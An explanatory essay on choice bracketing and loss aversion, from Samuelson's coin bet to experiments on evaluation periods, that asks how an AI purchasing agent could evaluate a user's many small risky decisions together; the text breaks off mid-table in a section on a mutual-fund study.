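# Should an AI assistant judge a person's risky decisions one by one or together?

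## Why people refuse bets one at a time that they would accept together

People often turn down a favorable bet offered once but accept it when it is repeated many times. Economists and psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, mostly in laboratory gambles and investor behavior. It now matters for the design of AI assistants too, because an assistant that handles hundreds of small decisions for one person can add up risks that the person has only faced one at a time.

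The best-known case comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Over lunch, Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. Each could choose a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague declined because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but said he would take the bet if he could make it a hundred times.

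A hundred tosses are attractive because each brings in $50 on average, for an expected total of $5,000. The colleague comes out ahead if he wins at least 34 of them, and his chance of winning fewer is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nonetheless thought his colleague's answer was a mistake. A hundred losses, though unlikely, would cost $10,000. He also proved that if a person maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring, that person cannot consistently accept the series.

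Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person. Economists who use it usually explain the refusal of a favorable bet by saying that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, gives the example of a person who has $100 and whose utility is the square root of wealth. Refusing Samuelson's bet leaves this person with a utility of 10. Accepting it gives an even chance of ending up with nothing or $300, so the expected utility is the average of 0 and 17.3, or about 8.7, and the person refuses.

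The diminishing utility of money can explain why somebody down to a last $100 would refuse the bet, but it works badly as an explanation for a professor. If he would refuse the bet at his present wealth, the dollars he stands to win must each add, on average, at most half the utility of the dollars he stands to lose. If he would also refuse it when $200 richer, the value of a dollar must halve again over the next $200, and so on. Thoma calculates that by the time he is $2,000 richer, a dollar can add no more than 0.2 percent of the utility that a dollar adds just below his present wealth. According to a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that Thoma cites, he should then turn down even a coin toss that would cost him $200 or win him $20,000. Hardly anyone is that cautious, and a man eager to make a hundred bets plainly isn't. The two best alternative explanations are how he groups the bets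 and how he counts their outcomes.

This grouping is called choice bracketing, a term that goes back to *Choice Bracketing* by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999). A person brackets broadly by assessing the consequences of many choices together, and narrowly by making each choice in isolation. Their review of the research found that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they could. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, which models narrow bracketing, lists labor supply, investment, retirement saving and consumption among the settings where later researchers have looked for it. Samuelson's colleague bracketed broadly when considering a hundred bets, but judged a single bet as though it were the only risk he would ever run. Thoma points out that people in fact face small gambles all their lives, such as buying concert tickets before they know whether they can find a date.

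Read and colleagues held that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices because it accounts for all the consequences. They also argued that narrow bracketing leads to better decisions in some situations.

### Gains, losses and the size of the bundle

The colleague's reason was that he would feel a loss more than a gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory, their account of risky choice, on the idea that people value changes in wealth rather than total wealth. People count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. This extra weight on losses is called loss aversion. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is the number by which a person multiplies losses, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion.

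The simplest value function of this kind takes gains at face value and multiplies losses by λ. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, applied it to Samuelson's bet with λ at 2.5. A single bet then has the value

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

and the person refuses. Two bets together have three possible totals: a gain of $400 with probability one quarter, a gain of $100 with probability one half, and a loss of $200 with probability one quarter. Their value is

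0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

and the same person, with the same dislike of losses, accepts.

Scoring the two tosses together instead of separately changes the value of only one outcome, a win and a loss. Somebody who scores each toss separately counts 200 for the win and −250 for the loss, which makes −50. Somebody who scores only the total counts a gain of 100, because the win offsets the loss before λ is applied. This outcome has a probability of one half, so the improvement of 150 adds 75 to the value of the pair, raising it from −50 (two bets at −25 each) to +25. Grouping makes no difference for a person whose λ is 1, because they value one bet at 50 and two at 100 under either method.

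The highest λ at which a person would still take a given number of bets is the probability-weighted gains divided by the probability-weighted losses.

| Bets | Possible totals, with probabilities | Value at λ = 2.5 | Highest acceptable λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$200 (1/2), −$100 (1/2) | −25 | 2 |
| 2 | +$400 (1/4), +$100 (1/2), −$200 (1/4) | +25 | 3 |
| 3 | +$600 (1/8), +$300 (3/8), $0 (3/8), −$300 (1/8) | +93.75 | 5 |

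The person is indifferent at the highest λ and refuses above it. This limit doesn't rise with every added bet. It stays at 5 when a fourth bet is added, because one win offsets two losses but not three, and then it rises again.

Benartzi and Thaler chose a λ of 2.5 to illustrate the point, but it doesn't quite fit Samuelson's friend, who Samuelson says also refused a sequence of two tosses. On this value function, that refusal implies a λ of at least 3, somewhat above the usual estimates, which Benartzi and Thaler put at around 2. His willingness to take a hundred bets sets almost no upper limit on λ, since the hundred would still be acceptable at a λ of 30,000.

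The refusal of two tosses is also evidence that the colleague wasn't indifferent to losses and simply following the rule "take whatever will probably leave me better off." Samuelson considered that rule and rejected it, because two tosses leave the colleague ahead with a probability of three quarters, so under the rule he should have accepted them. Loss aversion together with a bracket that widens with the offer accounts for all three of his answers, though three answers from one man are thin evidence.

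Benartzi and Thaler note that the person accepts the pair of bets only if he doesn't have to watch it play out. If he sees the first toss, registers a gain or a loss, and starts counting afresh for the second, he again values each bet at −25. His choice depends on how often he takes stock, and offering him a hundred bets together doesn't by itself stop him from taking stock after each one.

### Myopic loss aversion

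Benartzi and Thaler used the coin bet to help explain why stocks have paid so much more than bonds. Since 1926 American stocks had returned about 7 percent a year after inflation, and treasury bills less than 1 percent. Stocks should return more because they are riskier, but in 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that, on the standard theory, investors would demand a premium that large only if their coefficient of relative risk aversion were above 30. Other estimates put it close to 1. A person with a coefficient of 30 would be indifferent between a sure $51,209 and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. Economists call the unexplained size of the premium the equity premium puzzle.

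Benartzi and Thaler proposed that investors dislike losses and look at their portfolios too often, a combination they called myopic loss aversion. Each month is like one coin toss in a series. Stocks fall in many months but in far fewer decades, so an investor who checks often feels many losses, each at λ times its size, that later gains would have cancelled if the investor had waited. An investor can also fail to group holdings, by judging each stock separately instead of the portfolio as a whole.

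The important quantity in their account is the evaluation period, the time over which an investor adds up returns before feeling them as a gain or a loss. This is different from the planning horizon. A young worker may be saving for a retirement thirty years away and still feel good or bad every quarter when the mutual fund statement arrives. That worker has a planning horizon of thirty years and an evaluation period of three months, and in the model will invest much like someone who needs the money in three months.

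Benartzi and Thaler reversed Mehra and Prescott's question and asked how often investors would have to evaluate their portfolios to find stocks and bonds equally attractive. For each holding period from one to eighteen months, they drew 10,000 samples from the monthly returns for 1926 to 1990. They valued the results using Kahneman and Tversky's published parameters, including a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25. Stocks and bonds were equally attractive at an evaluation period of about a year (11 to 12 months in the comparison they trusted most). With that period, the best portfolio held roughly half its money in stocks, which was also the most common split among members of TIAA-CREF, the big retirement plan for American universities.

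Loss aversion accounts for most of this result. When Benartzi and Thaler dropped the other features of prospect theory and used true probabilities and a straight-line value function like the one in the coin example, the break-even period at a λ of 2.25 shortened to 8 months. Returning it to 12 months required a λ of 2.77. The length of the period also matters a great deal. An investor who evaluated their portfolio once every twenty years would be content with a premium of 1.4 percent a year, but stocks had actually paid 6.5 percent. Benartzi and Thaler called the difference of 5.1 percentage points "the price of excessive vigilance."

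Benartzi and Thaler inferred the one-year period from returns rather than observing it. They argued that it was plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest reports once a year, but conceded that there was no way to prove any particular explanation correct. Their work does show that an ordinary degree of loss aversion, combined with an ordinary habit of checking returns, is enough to make people very reluctant to take good risks.

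Some investors also have practical reasons to evaluate their results often. Benartzi and Thaler acknowledge that a temporary fall may hurt someone saving for retirement only psychologically, because only the final sum matters. But a university that spends a fixed share of its endowment has to cut programs in a year when the endowment drops, and a later recovery doesn't restore what was lost that year. Any scheme for judging risks together needs a way to distinguish real interim losses like these from purely psychological ones.

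Benartzi and Thaler treated loss aversion as a fact about people's preferences, but they treated the frequency of evaluation as a policy that people could in principle change.

### What an assistant changes

People mostly keep judging risks one at a time because their decisions arrive separately, in different parts of their lives, and few people could work out what a year's small risks add up to even if they wanted to. An assistant that handles those decisions has them all in one place, so it can quickly calculate the distribution of the total and act on it.

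A traveler takes twenty trips a year and cancels about one in ten. A refundable ticket costs $240 and a nonrefundable one $200. Measured against the refundable ticket, the nonrefundable one gains the traveler $40 if the trip goes ahead and loses $200 if it is canceled, for an average gain of $16. But with a λ of 2.5, the value of a single nonrefundable ticket is 36 − 50 = −14, so the traveler buys the refundable one every time. Over the year, nonrefundable tickets would save $320 on average. If cancellations are independent, the chance of ending the year behind is about 13 percent, and the twenty tickets together have a value of about +267 with the same value function and λ. The traveler may never do this calculation, but an assistant with access to the calendar and old receipts could do it before booking the first flight.

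Agents that spend their users' money already exist. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user gives them access to, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune on December 2 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI was then extending them from plans that start at $100 a month for individuals to subscribers who pay $20. Dots keep working while the user is away and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) wrote at their launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples: a Dot notices that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user approves, asks the store for a refund.

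For now, the user judges each purchase separately. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check for every purchase as a selling point. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before each payment the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The check guards against fraud and error, but it also sets a narrow bracket, because the user sees only that purchase and has nothing to compare it with.

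OpenAI doesn't expect this to last. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes a company statement that users will in time delegate purchases entirely, by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods and approving in advance whatever falls within them. A user who sets a travel budget for the year has approved a bundle of purchases, perhaps without thinking of it that way, and has left the individual tickets to the agent. For now the stakes are modest, closer to a plane ticket than to a pension, because the Wallet launched only for US subscribers to the Pro plan, and Constantin reports that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents.

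Even the plane ticket example raises the question of whether an agent may accept a risk that the person would refuse. The traveler has bought the refundable fare every time, and each purchase is evidence of what the traveler wants. But the agent has the year's budget and a calculation that favors the nonrefundable fare over twenty purchases.

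## Calculating whether the bundle is better than its parts

An assistant should at least get the arithmetic right before it buys twenty nonrefundable tickets for someone who has always refused them. The calculation takes five steps, and the traveler's year is a simple example of all five.

1. List the risky decisions the person expects to face over some period. The traveler expects twenty trips in a year.
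2. Put every outcome in one unit and measure it against the same alternative. Here the unit is dollars saved or lost compared with the refundable fare.
3. Estimate the probabilities for each decision. Each ticket saves $40 or, 10 percent of the time, loses $200, so its average gain of $16 comes with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of $72.
4. Estimate how far the outcomes depend on one another. Five trips to the same client may all fall through together.
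5. Combine the decisions into one distribution for the total, and compare it with refusing them all. If cancellations are independent, the traveler gains $320 on average, with a standard deviation of about $322.

A spreadsheet can do the last step when the bets are identical and independent. For a mixed list of bets, the assistant can simulate the year many thousands of times and count how often each total occurs.

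People are bad at working out the combined risk of a series of gambles in their heads. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business graduate students judged simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. They realized that the possible totals spread out more as the number of plays increases, but they overestimated the chance of losing money over the whole series. Their judgments of how risky a series was tracked that overestimate more closely than the spread. Someone who turns down a series because they overestimate the chance of a loss might change their mind after seeing the correct probability.

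### A hundred independent bets

Each toss in Samuelson's bet lands $150 above or below its average gain of $50, so its standard deviation is $150. When bets are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. A hundred tosses therefore have an average total gain of $5,000, with a variance of 100 × 150² = 2,250,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. The average grows a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold, so the chance of losing money over the hundred tosses is about 0.04 percent.

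The bettor still has far more money at stake than before. Samuelson distinguished between adding risks, which is what his colleague asked for, and subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Each owner becomes safer only if the company also takes on more owners, so that each holds a smaller share of more ships. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1.

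| | Average | Standard deviation | Worst outcome | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | +$50 | $150 | −$100 | 50% |
| A hundred bets, $200 against $100 | +$5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 | 0.04% |
| A hundred bets, $2 against $1 | +$50 | $15 | −$100 | 0.04% |

Bundling a person's decisions usually adds up the amounts at risk. Twenty nonrefundable tickets at $200 each put $4,000 at risk instead of $200. The chance of ending up behind also rises, from 10 percent for one ticket to about 13 percent for twenty. The bundle's advantage is a higher ratio of average gain to standard deviation, which is about 1 for the twenty tickets and less than 0.25 for one.

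To rank bundles, an assistant needs the whole distribution of outcomes, including the size of the rare losses, which the last column of the table leaves out. Samuelson gave the example of a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49, which few people could afford and fewer would take. He also showed that always picking whichever option will more probably leave a person better off can lead to circular preferences. Suppose option X has a 51 percent chance of gaining $10 and otherwise loses $1,000, while option Z has a 51 percent chance of losing $10 and otherwise gains $1,000. A person following the rule would choose X over doing nothing, and doing nothing over Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X about 74 percent of the time, so the person would also choose Z over X.

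### Bets that fail together

The standard deviation of $1,500 depends on the tosses being independent. If every pair of bets has the same correlation ρ, the variance of n bets, each with variance σ², is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ runs from 0, for unrelated bets, to 1, for bets that always win or lose together. With a hundred bets, the factor in parentheses contains 99ρ, so even a small correlation has a large effect. The loss probabilities below use the normal approximation, which treats the total as following a bell curve.

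| Correlation between any two bets | Standard deviation of 100 bets | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | about $2,100 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | about $3,700 | 9% |
| 0.1 | about $5,000 | 16% |
| 0.3 | about $8,300 | 27% |

All five bundles have the same average of $5,000. At a correlation of 0.3, adding more bets barely lowers the chance of a loss, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as the average. The chance would still be about 27 percent with a thousand bets or a million.

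The correlation doesn't fully describe the danger either. Suppose that with probability 0.3 a single toss decides all hundred bets, and that otherwise the tosses are independent. Any two bets then have a correlation of exactly 0.3, but the chance of an overall loss is about 15 percent instead of 27 percent. Nearly every overall loss is now the full $10,000, though.

The same thing can happen to the traveler. Suppose that in one year out of twenty an illness or a lost job cancels every trip, and that in other years each trip has about a 5 percent chance of cancellation. Each ticket still has a 10 percent chance of being wasted, and the bundle still gains $320 on average. The chance of ending the year behind falls from 13 percent to about 7 percent, but a year in which every trip is canceled loses $4,000. For the loss-averse traveler who multiplies losses by 2.5, the value of the twenty tickets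 drops from about +267 to about +14. An assistant that learned only the overall cancellation rate from old receipts would miss this risk, especially if the receipts came from years when the traveler was healthy and employed.

Errors in the estimates also behave like correlated bets. The nonrefundable fare is favorable only if the chance of cancellation is below one in six. If the assistant assumes 10 percent and the true chance is 18 percent, it makes the same mistake on all twenty tickets, and each additional ticket increases the expected loss.

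### Running out of money on the way

The 0.04 percent figure also applies only to someone who will play all hundred tosses whatever happens. Someone with only $300 has to stop when the money is gone, and may not get that far.

Let q be the probability that this person's money ever falls $100 below its present level. Half the time that happens on the next toss. The other half of the time the money rises by $200, and it would then have to fall by $100 three separate times to end up $100 below where it started. Each of those falls has probability q, so

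q = 0.5 + 0.5q³.

Because the odds favor the player, the correct solution is the smaller one, q ≈ 0.618, rather than q = 1. Someone with $300 goes broke after three $100 falls, which has a probability of 0.618³, or about 24 percent.

This figure assumes unlimited play, but stopping after a hundred tosses hardly changes it, because most of the danger comes early. The player loses the first three tosses in a row 12.5 percent of the time, and nearly nine tenths of all ruins happen within the first twelve tosses. A hundred of these bets almost never lose money for somebody with $10,000 to spare, but they ruin almost a quarter of the people who start with $300. With $1,000, the risk of ruin falls to about 0.8 percent. Samuelson noted that even a casino, which sets the odds in its own favor, can never guarantee that a run of bad luck won't bankrupt it.

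An assistant can run into this problem well before its user is broke. If the user has told it to stop after losing $300, there is a 24 percent chance that it will have to stop before the later bets can make up for the early losses. The limit may still be a good idea, but the assistant should calculate the distribution with the limit in place and shouldn't present the hundred-bet total as what the user will get.

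### What expected utility says about the series

The calculation so far describes the bundle but doesn't determine who should accept it. By Samuelson's theorem, someone who maximizes expected utility should refuse the series if they would refuse the single bet at every wealth level they might reach during it. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* points out that for a hundred tosses, those levels range from $9,900 below the person's current wealth to $19,800 above it.

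The proof works backward from the last toss. By assumption, the person would rather skip the hundredth toss, whatever their wealth after the first 99. Expected utility at the outset is an average over all the ways those 99 tosses could turn out, so agreeing to 99 tosses is better than agreeing to 100. By the same reasoning, 98 tosses are better than 99, and so on down to none.

A person with the utility function −e^(−0.005x), where x is the number of dollars gained, meets the condition exactly. For this person, doing nothing has a utility of −1 and a single toss has an expected utility of −1.0083. Each further toss makes the offer worse by multiplying the expected utility by 1.0083, so a hundred tosses have an expected utility of about −2.29.

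According to *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002), the economist Stephen Ross showed that only two kinds of utility function treat every bet the same way at all wealth levels: straight lines, which accept any favorable bet, and exponential functions like the one above. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem. A long series may be worth taking if single tosses become acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes don't become infinitely bad.

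The loss-averse bettor with a λ of 2.5 is an exception to the theorem of just this kind, provided the reference point stays where the bettor began. This bettor would refuse a single toss. But if they had already won one, they would be $200 up and would accept a second, since it could only leave them with a larger or smaller gain. If they had lost the first toss, they would also accept a second, since it would give them an even chance of getting back above the starting point. The theorem doesn't apply because they refuse the bet at their starting wealth but not at the levels the series would take them to.

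Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a series of individually unacceptable bets is consistent with expected utility and not unusual. He looked for utility functions under which a person would accept any sufficiently long series of good bets. Roughly, more money must always be able to add utility, and utility mustn't fall too fast as losses grow. As the bets accumulate, the chance of being behind shrinks exponentially but the possible loss grows, so the series becomes acceptable only if the first effect outweighs the second. Hammarlid states the condition for a given bet. With Samuelson's odds, it allows the badness of losses to grow by up to about 62 percent for each further $100 lost. Simple loss aversion stays well within this limit because it makes the badness of a loss proportional to its size. That is why the hundred bets remain attractive even at absurdly high values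 of λ.

Hammarlid extended the result to bets that depend on one another. In one example, a player wins $2 or loses $1, with an even chance of winning after a win but only a 7 in 24 chance after a loss. The player wins 7 plays out of 19 in the long run, for an average gain of about 11 cents a play, although every play that follows a loss is unfavorable by itself. Some people who dislike risk would still accept a long enough series, but the badness of losses can now grow by only about 7 percent with each dollar. Independent bets with the same share of wins would allow 11 percent, so the poorer odds explain part of the drop and the streaks explain the rest.

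### People who become less cautious as they get richer

Economists usually assume that people mind a risk of a given dollar size less as their wealth increases, and Samuelson's footnote suggests that this could make a long series of bets acceptable. Whelan (2024) concluded the opposite in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*. Such people accept a given number of bets if their wealth is above a threshold and refuse if it is below, and the threshold rises with the number of bets. The table gives some of Whelan's figures for Samuelson's bet, assuming a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which is a fairly ordinary degree of caution.

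| Bets | Worst possible loss | Lowest wealth at which the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $401 |
| 2 | $200 | $435 |
| 5 | $500 | $580 |
| 8 | $800 | $815 |
| 11 | $1,100 | $1,103 |

Somebody with $410 takes one bet but refuses two, the reverse of what Samuelson's colleague wanted. Whelan explains that, for small bets, the average gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the penalty for risk grows faster because it depends on the average squared change in wealth.

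Whelan's result is about people who are close to ruin, so it conflicts with Ross's less than it seems to. In Whelan's examples, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, which breaks Ross's condition on losses. Whelan also leaves out any series of bets that could wipe the person out. The table reflects both choices. The person needs $301 more than the worst possible loss to accept one bet, but only $3 more to accept eleven. At eleven bets, almost anyone who could cover the worst case would accept, and the threshold keeps rising mostly because the worst case grows.

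We can learn little from it about a professor, as Whelan recognizes. A person with wealth of $10,001 would refuse the hundred bets only with a coefficient above 8.5, and a single bet only with a coefficient above 48, so no coefficient would lead them to refuse one bet but accept a hundred. Whelan concludes that the odd part of the colleague's answer was probably refusing the single toss, and that loss aversion is the most likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to the traveler's tickets. For a person with $50,000 and a coefficient of 2, the risk in one nonrefundable ticket lowers the value of its $16 average gain by only about ten cents. If that were the traveler's true attitude to risk, the assistant could buy the cheaper ticket every time without bundling.

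Whelan also finds that a bundle can be better than refusing everything and still be too big. A person with $1,719 and a coefficient of 1.5, offered even chances of winning $110 or losing $100, would accept twelve such bets but would prefer six. An assistant that compares the whole bundle only with doing nothing would take all twelve. It should also try smaller bundles and check how the total changes when it leaves out each decision in turn, since a good bundle can easily include a bad bet.

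The other concerns the right to stop. Samuelson's colleague was offering to commit to all hundred tosses, but an assistant can usually reconsider after each one. Whelan cites a result by the economist Christian Gollier that people who become less cautious with wealth will accept a bet as part of a series they can leave, even though they would refuse it alone. For example, a person with $390 and a coefficient of 2 refuses both a single one of Samuelson's bets and a fixed pair. But they accept if they can play once and go on only if they win, because a win would make them rich enough to want the second toss and a loss would end the game. So the assistant should model the choices it will actually have, including quitting.

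### The long-run argument against risk aversion

Expected utility explains caution by the shape of a person's utility for money. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another explanation, risk-weighted expected utility, in which a person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of an option even if every dollar is worth the same to them. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that far. If the function squares the probability, Samuelson's bet has the value

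−100 + 300 × 0.5² = −25,

and the person refuses. Squaring the probability amounts to playing the bet twice and counting only the worse result, on average.

Under the same rule, two bets together have a value of −12.50, and three have a value of about +9.40. For a hundred, Thoma reports about +4,005 in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. An exact calculation with the same formula gives about +4,155, which doesn't affect the argument. This person therefore gives the colleague's answers to both the single bet and the hundred, without loss aversion or diminishing utility of money. Under this rule, the traveler would similarly refuse up to four nonrefundable tickets but accept five.

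Thoma objected that this success is only apparent, because people face many small gambles over their lives. Decision theorists generally hold that a choice based on a small part of one's situation is rational only if one would make the same choice after considering all of it. Someone who considers a whole lifetime of small risks, and chooses resolutely by carrying out the plan that looked best at the start, should then evaluate each gamble as one of thousands. As the number of bets grows, the risk-weighted value per bet approaches the plain average, so this person takes nearly every favorable small bet, just as someone with no aversion to risk would. On this argument, the theory fails in its aim of showing that ordinary caution about small stakes is reasonable.

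In one of Thoma's examples, a person chooses between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that may be late or early. With stakes like those of Samuelson's bet, someone who plans two days at once will cycle on both, and someone who plans three days at once will take the train on all three. Adding a risky lunch to the two-day plan can also change how the person gets to work, although the lunch has no effect on the train. An assistant that bundles decisions for such a person could get a different answer just by planning three days at once instead of two.

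A defender of Buchak's theory could say that people are free to choose how many decisions to consider at once. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit almost any behavior. The same person could accept every bet or none, depending on how they group them, and their attitude to risk would no longer determine what they should do.

### Where the long-run argument stops working

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson tried to prove the mathematical claims behind such arguments and found that the claims have many exceptions. According to Wilkinson's theorems, if a choice between two options recurs often enough, risk-averse people will come to prefer the option with the higher average. A second pair of theorems extends this result to a choice that a person faces only once, as long as enough other risky decisions follow it.

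The first result is sound for risk-weighted utility with a smooth weighting function and every extra dollar valued the same, but it is too broad for expected utility. Wilkinson requires only that a person's aversion to risks of a given size steadily rise or fall with wealth. The utility function −e^(−0.001x) − e^(−0.01x) meets this condition, since a person with it grows less cautious as they get richer. But this person refuses one of Samuelson's bets and any larger number of them, because each added bet makes the second term about 43 percent worse on average. The proof treats large losses as negligible once they are improbable enough, but here the losses get worse faster than they get less likely. The theorem also needs Ross's limit on how fast utility may fall.

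Even where the theorems hold, the repetitions they require can take longer than a lifetime. Wilkinson compares a donation that will certainly cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people. The second cures slightly more people on average. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number cured will prefer it only after more than 2,540 repetitions, which would take about 49 years at one donation a week. A donor with logarithmic utility needs 5,060. Under the risk-weighted rule that squares probabilities, the risky donations become better only after about 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson mistakenly gives 11, but eleven risky donations have a risk-weighted value of about 1.1, against 11 for eleven safe ones. Samuelson's bet needs only three repetitions under the same rule because its average gain is a third of its standard deviation, while the risky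 donation's average advantage over the safe one is about a thousandth of its standard deviation.

The correction supports Wilkinson's argument that real people don't live long enough for repetition to overcome every kind of caution. For any fixed number of repetitions, some people are risk-averse enough to keep choosing the safe option, and those with exponential utility functions never switch, no matter how many repetitions there are.

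Options with equal averages are another exception. A risk-averse donor offered either one cure for certain or an even chance of two cures or none prefers the certain cure, however many times the choice is repeated. Likewise, an assistant choosing between a fairly priced insurance policy and no insurance can't cite the long run as a reason to drop the policy, because going without insurance gains nothing on average.

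High stakes matter more in practice. A large enough decision will still stand out, however many small bets surround it. The person who squares probabilities values a hundred of Samuelson's bets at about +4,155 together. If they have already accepted those and are offered one more bet a hundred times the size, with an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, they should refuse it. Its average gain is $5,000, but the small bets can't cushion a $10,000 loss, so adding it lowers the value of the whole bundle to about +2,080. Wilkinson gives choosing a career and a political leader's decision to start a war as examples of decisions that people may face only once.

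The last exception concerns decisions near the end of life, and it applies only to people who reject resolute choice. If someone evaluates each decision by what still lies ahead, they judge the final one by itself and the few before it alongside only a few others. Wilkinson notes that this fits the usual advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches. A resolute person would follow the original plan to the end.

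Thoma and Wilkinson disagree more about what counts as a real alternative to risk neutrality than about the mathematics. Thoma thinks a theory adds nothing if it recommends nearly the same small choices as risk neutrality, while Wilkinson thinks it is enough for the theory to differ on the most important choices. Thoma's argument is more relevant to an assistant that mostly books tickets and compares prices, as long as the person cares about the total and the bets are independent, but it doesn't justify treating a mortgage the same way.

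### A checklist for adding decisions together

An assistant, or someone auditing one, can treat the sum as a sound guide when all of these hold:

- A good outcome in one decision can actually make up for a bad one in another. Forty dollars saved on each of five flights makes up for a $200 ticket that went to waste, but no number of cheap flights makes up for missing a funeral.
- The assistant has looked for single events, such as an illness or a lost job, that could spoil many of the decisions at once, and the bundle is still acceptable with those events included.
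- The person can pay for a bad run in the middle without borrowing, missing a bill or hitting a limit that would cut the series short.
- No single decision supplies most of the spread. A very large one needs its own assessment.
- The person will really face about as many of these decisions as the calculation assumes, and the average gain is large enough, compared with the spread, to show up within that number.
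- The bundle stays favorable if the estimates are all somewhat too optimistic in the same direction.
- Leaving out any one decision, or making the whole bundle smaller, wouldn't improve it.

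## What experiments show about judging risks together

A person may make the same choices even after an assistant correctly adds up the risks of several decisions. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people take more risk when they face several bets at once, usually by varying how often participants see their results and make decisions.

### The classic design

The economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters created the test that most later researchers copied, in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997). In each of nine rounds, students received some money and decided how much of it to bet. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake and otherwise lost it, so the average gain was about 17 percent of the stake. One group decided every round and saw each result immediately. The other group chose one amount to bet in each of the next three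 rounds, then saw all three results together. Students who decided every round bet about half their money on average, while those who decided every third round bet about two thirds.

Loss aversion predicts a difference in this direction. A single round loses money two times out of three. One win more than covers two losses, so three rounds together lose money only if all three fail, which happens about 30 percent of the time. On the simple value function that multiplies losses by λ, a person accepts one round if λ is below 1.25, and three rounds together if it is below about 1.56. The function therefore predicts that only people with a λ between those values will accept three rounds together but refuse one, and that someone with a λ of 2, close to the usual estimates, will bet nothing in either group. It correctly predicts which group bets more, but it poorly predicts how much people bet.

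Thaler, Tversky and colleagues tested the idea with simulated investments in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997). Eighty undergraduates divided their money between a fund that behaved like stocks and a steadier one that behaved like bonds. Those who saw yearly returns put 28.7 percentage points more into stocks than those who saw monthly returns. The students with the most frequent feedback also earned the least. When the experimenters added the same amount to every payoff, enough to eliminate losses, participants took more risk. The spread of payoffs was unchanged, so this is good evidence that they had been avoiding losses in particular.

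In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), the economists Haigh and List reported that futures and options traders from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade showed the effect more strongly than students did. They had expected it to be much weaker among the traders, because they suspected that students showed it from inexperience. The stakes were small for professional traders, who could gain at most $10 or lose at most $4 on each gamble.

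### A year with real mutual funds

The experiments above used short sessions and mostly bets unlike anything a saver would buy. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a financial company could get its clients to take more risk by reporting returns in a more aggregated form. In the summer of 2008, they recruited 597 American adults and gave each of them $325 to divide among four real index funds, which held US stocks, international stocks, bonds and money-market securities. Participants could change their portfolio at any time, and after a year they received whatever it was worth.

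The experimenters randomly varied four things. They paid half the participants to check their returns every week and the other half to check every six months. Some participants saw a single return for the whole portfolio, and others saw one for each fund. Most also saw graphs of either one-year returns or annualized five-year returns from the past. Some could use the graphs to look up any mix of funds, while others could look up only one type of fund at a time.

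None of the four changes significantly increased the share that participants initially put into stocks, which averaged about 66 percent.

| More aggregated version | Effect on stock share, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Earlier finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every six months instead of weekly | −0.03 | no higher than +3.6 | +28.7 |
| One return for the portfolio instead of one per fund | −1.7 | −5.4 to +2.0 | +4.2 |
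| Five-year history instead of one-year | about −2 | −5.7 to +1.6 | +19 to +41 |
| History of any mix instead of single funds | +0.5 | −3.2 to +4.2 | none given |

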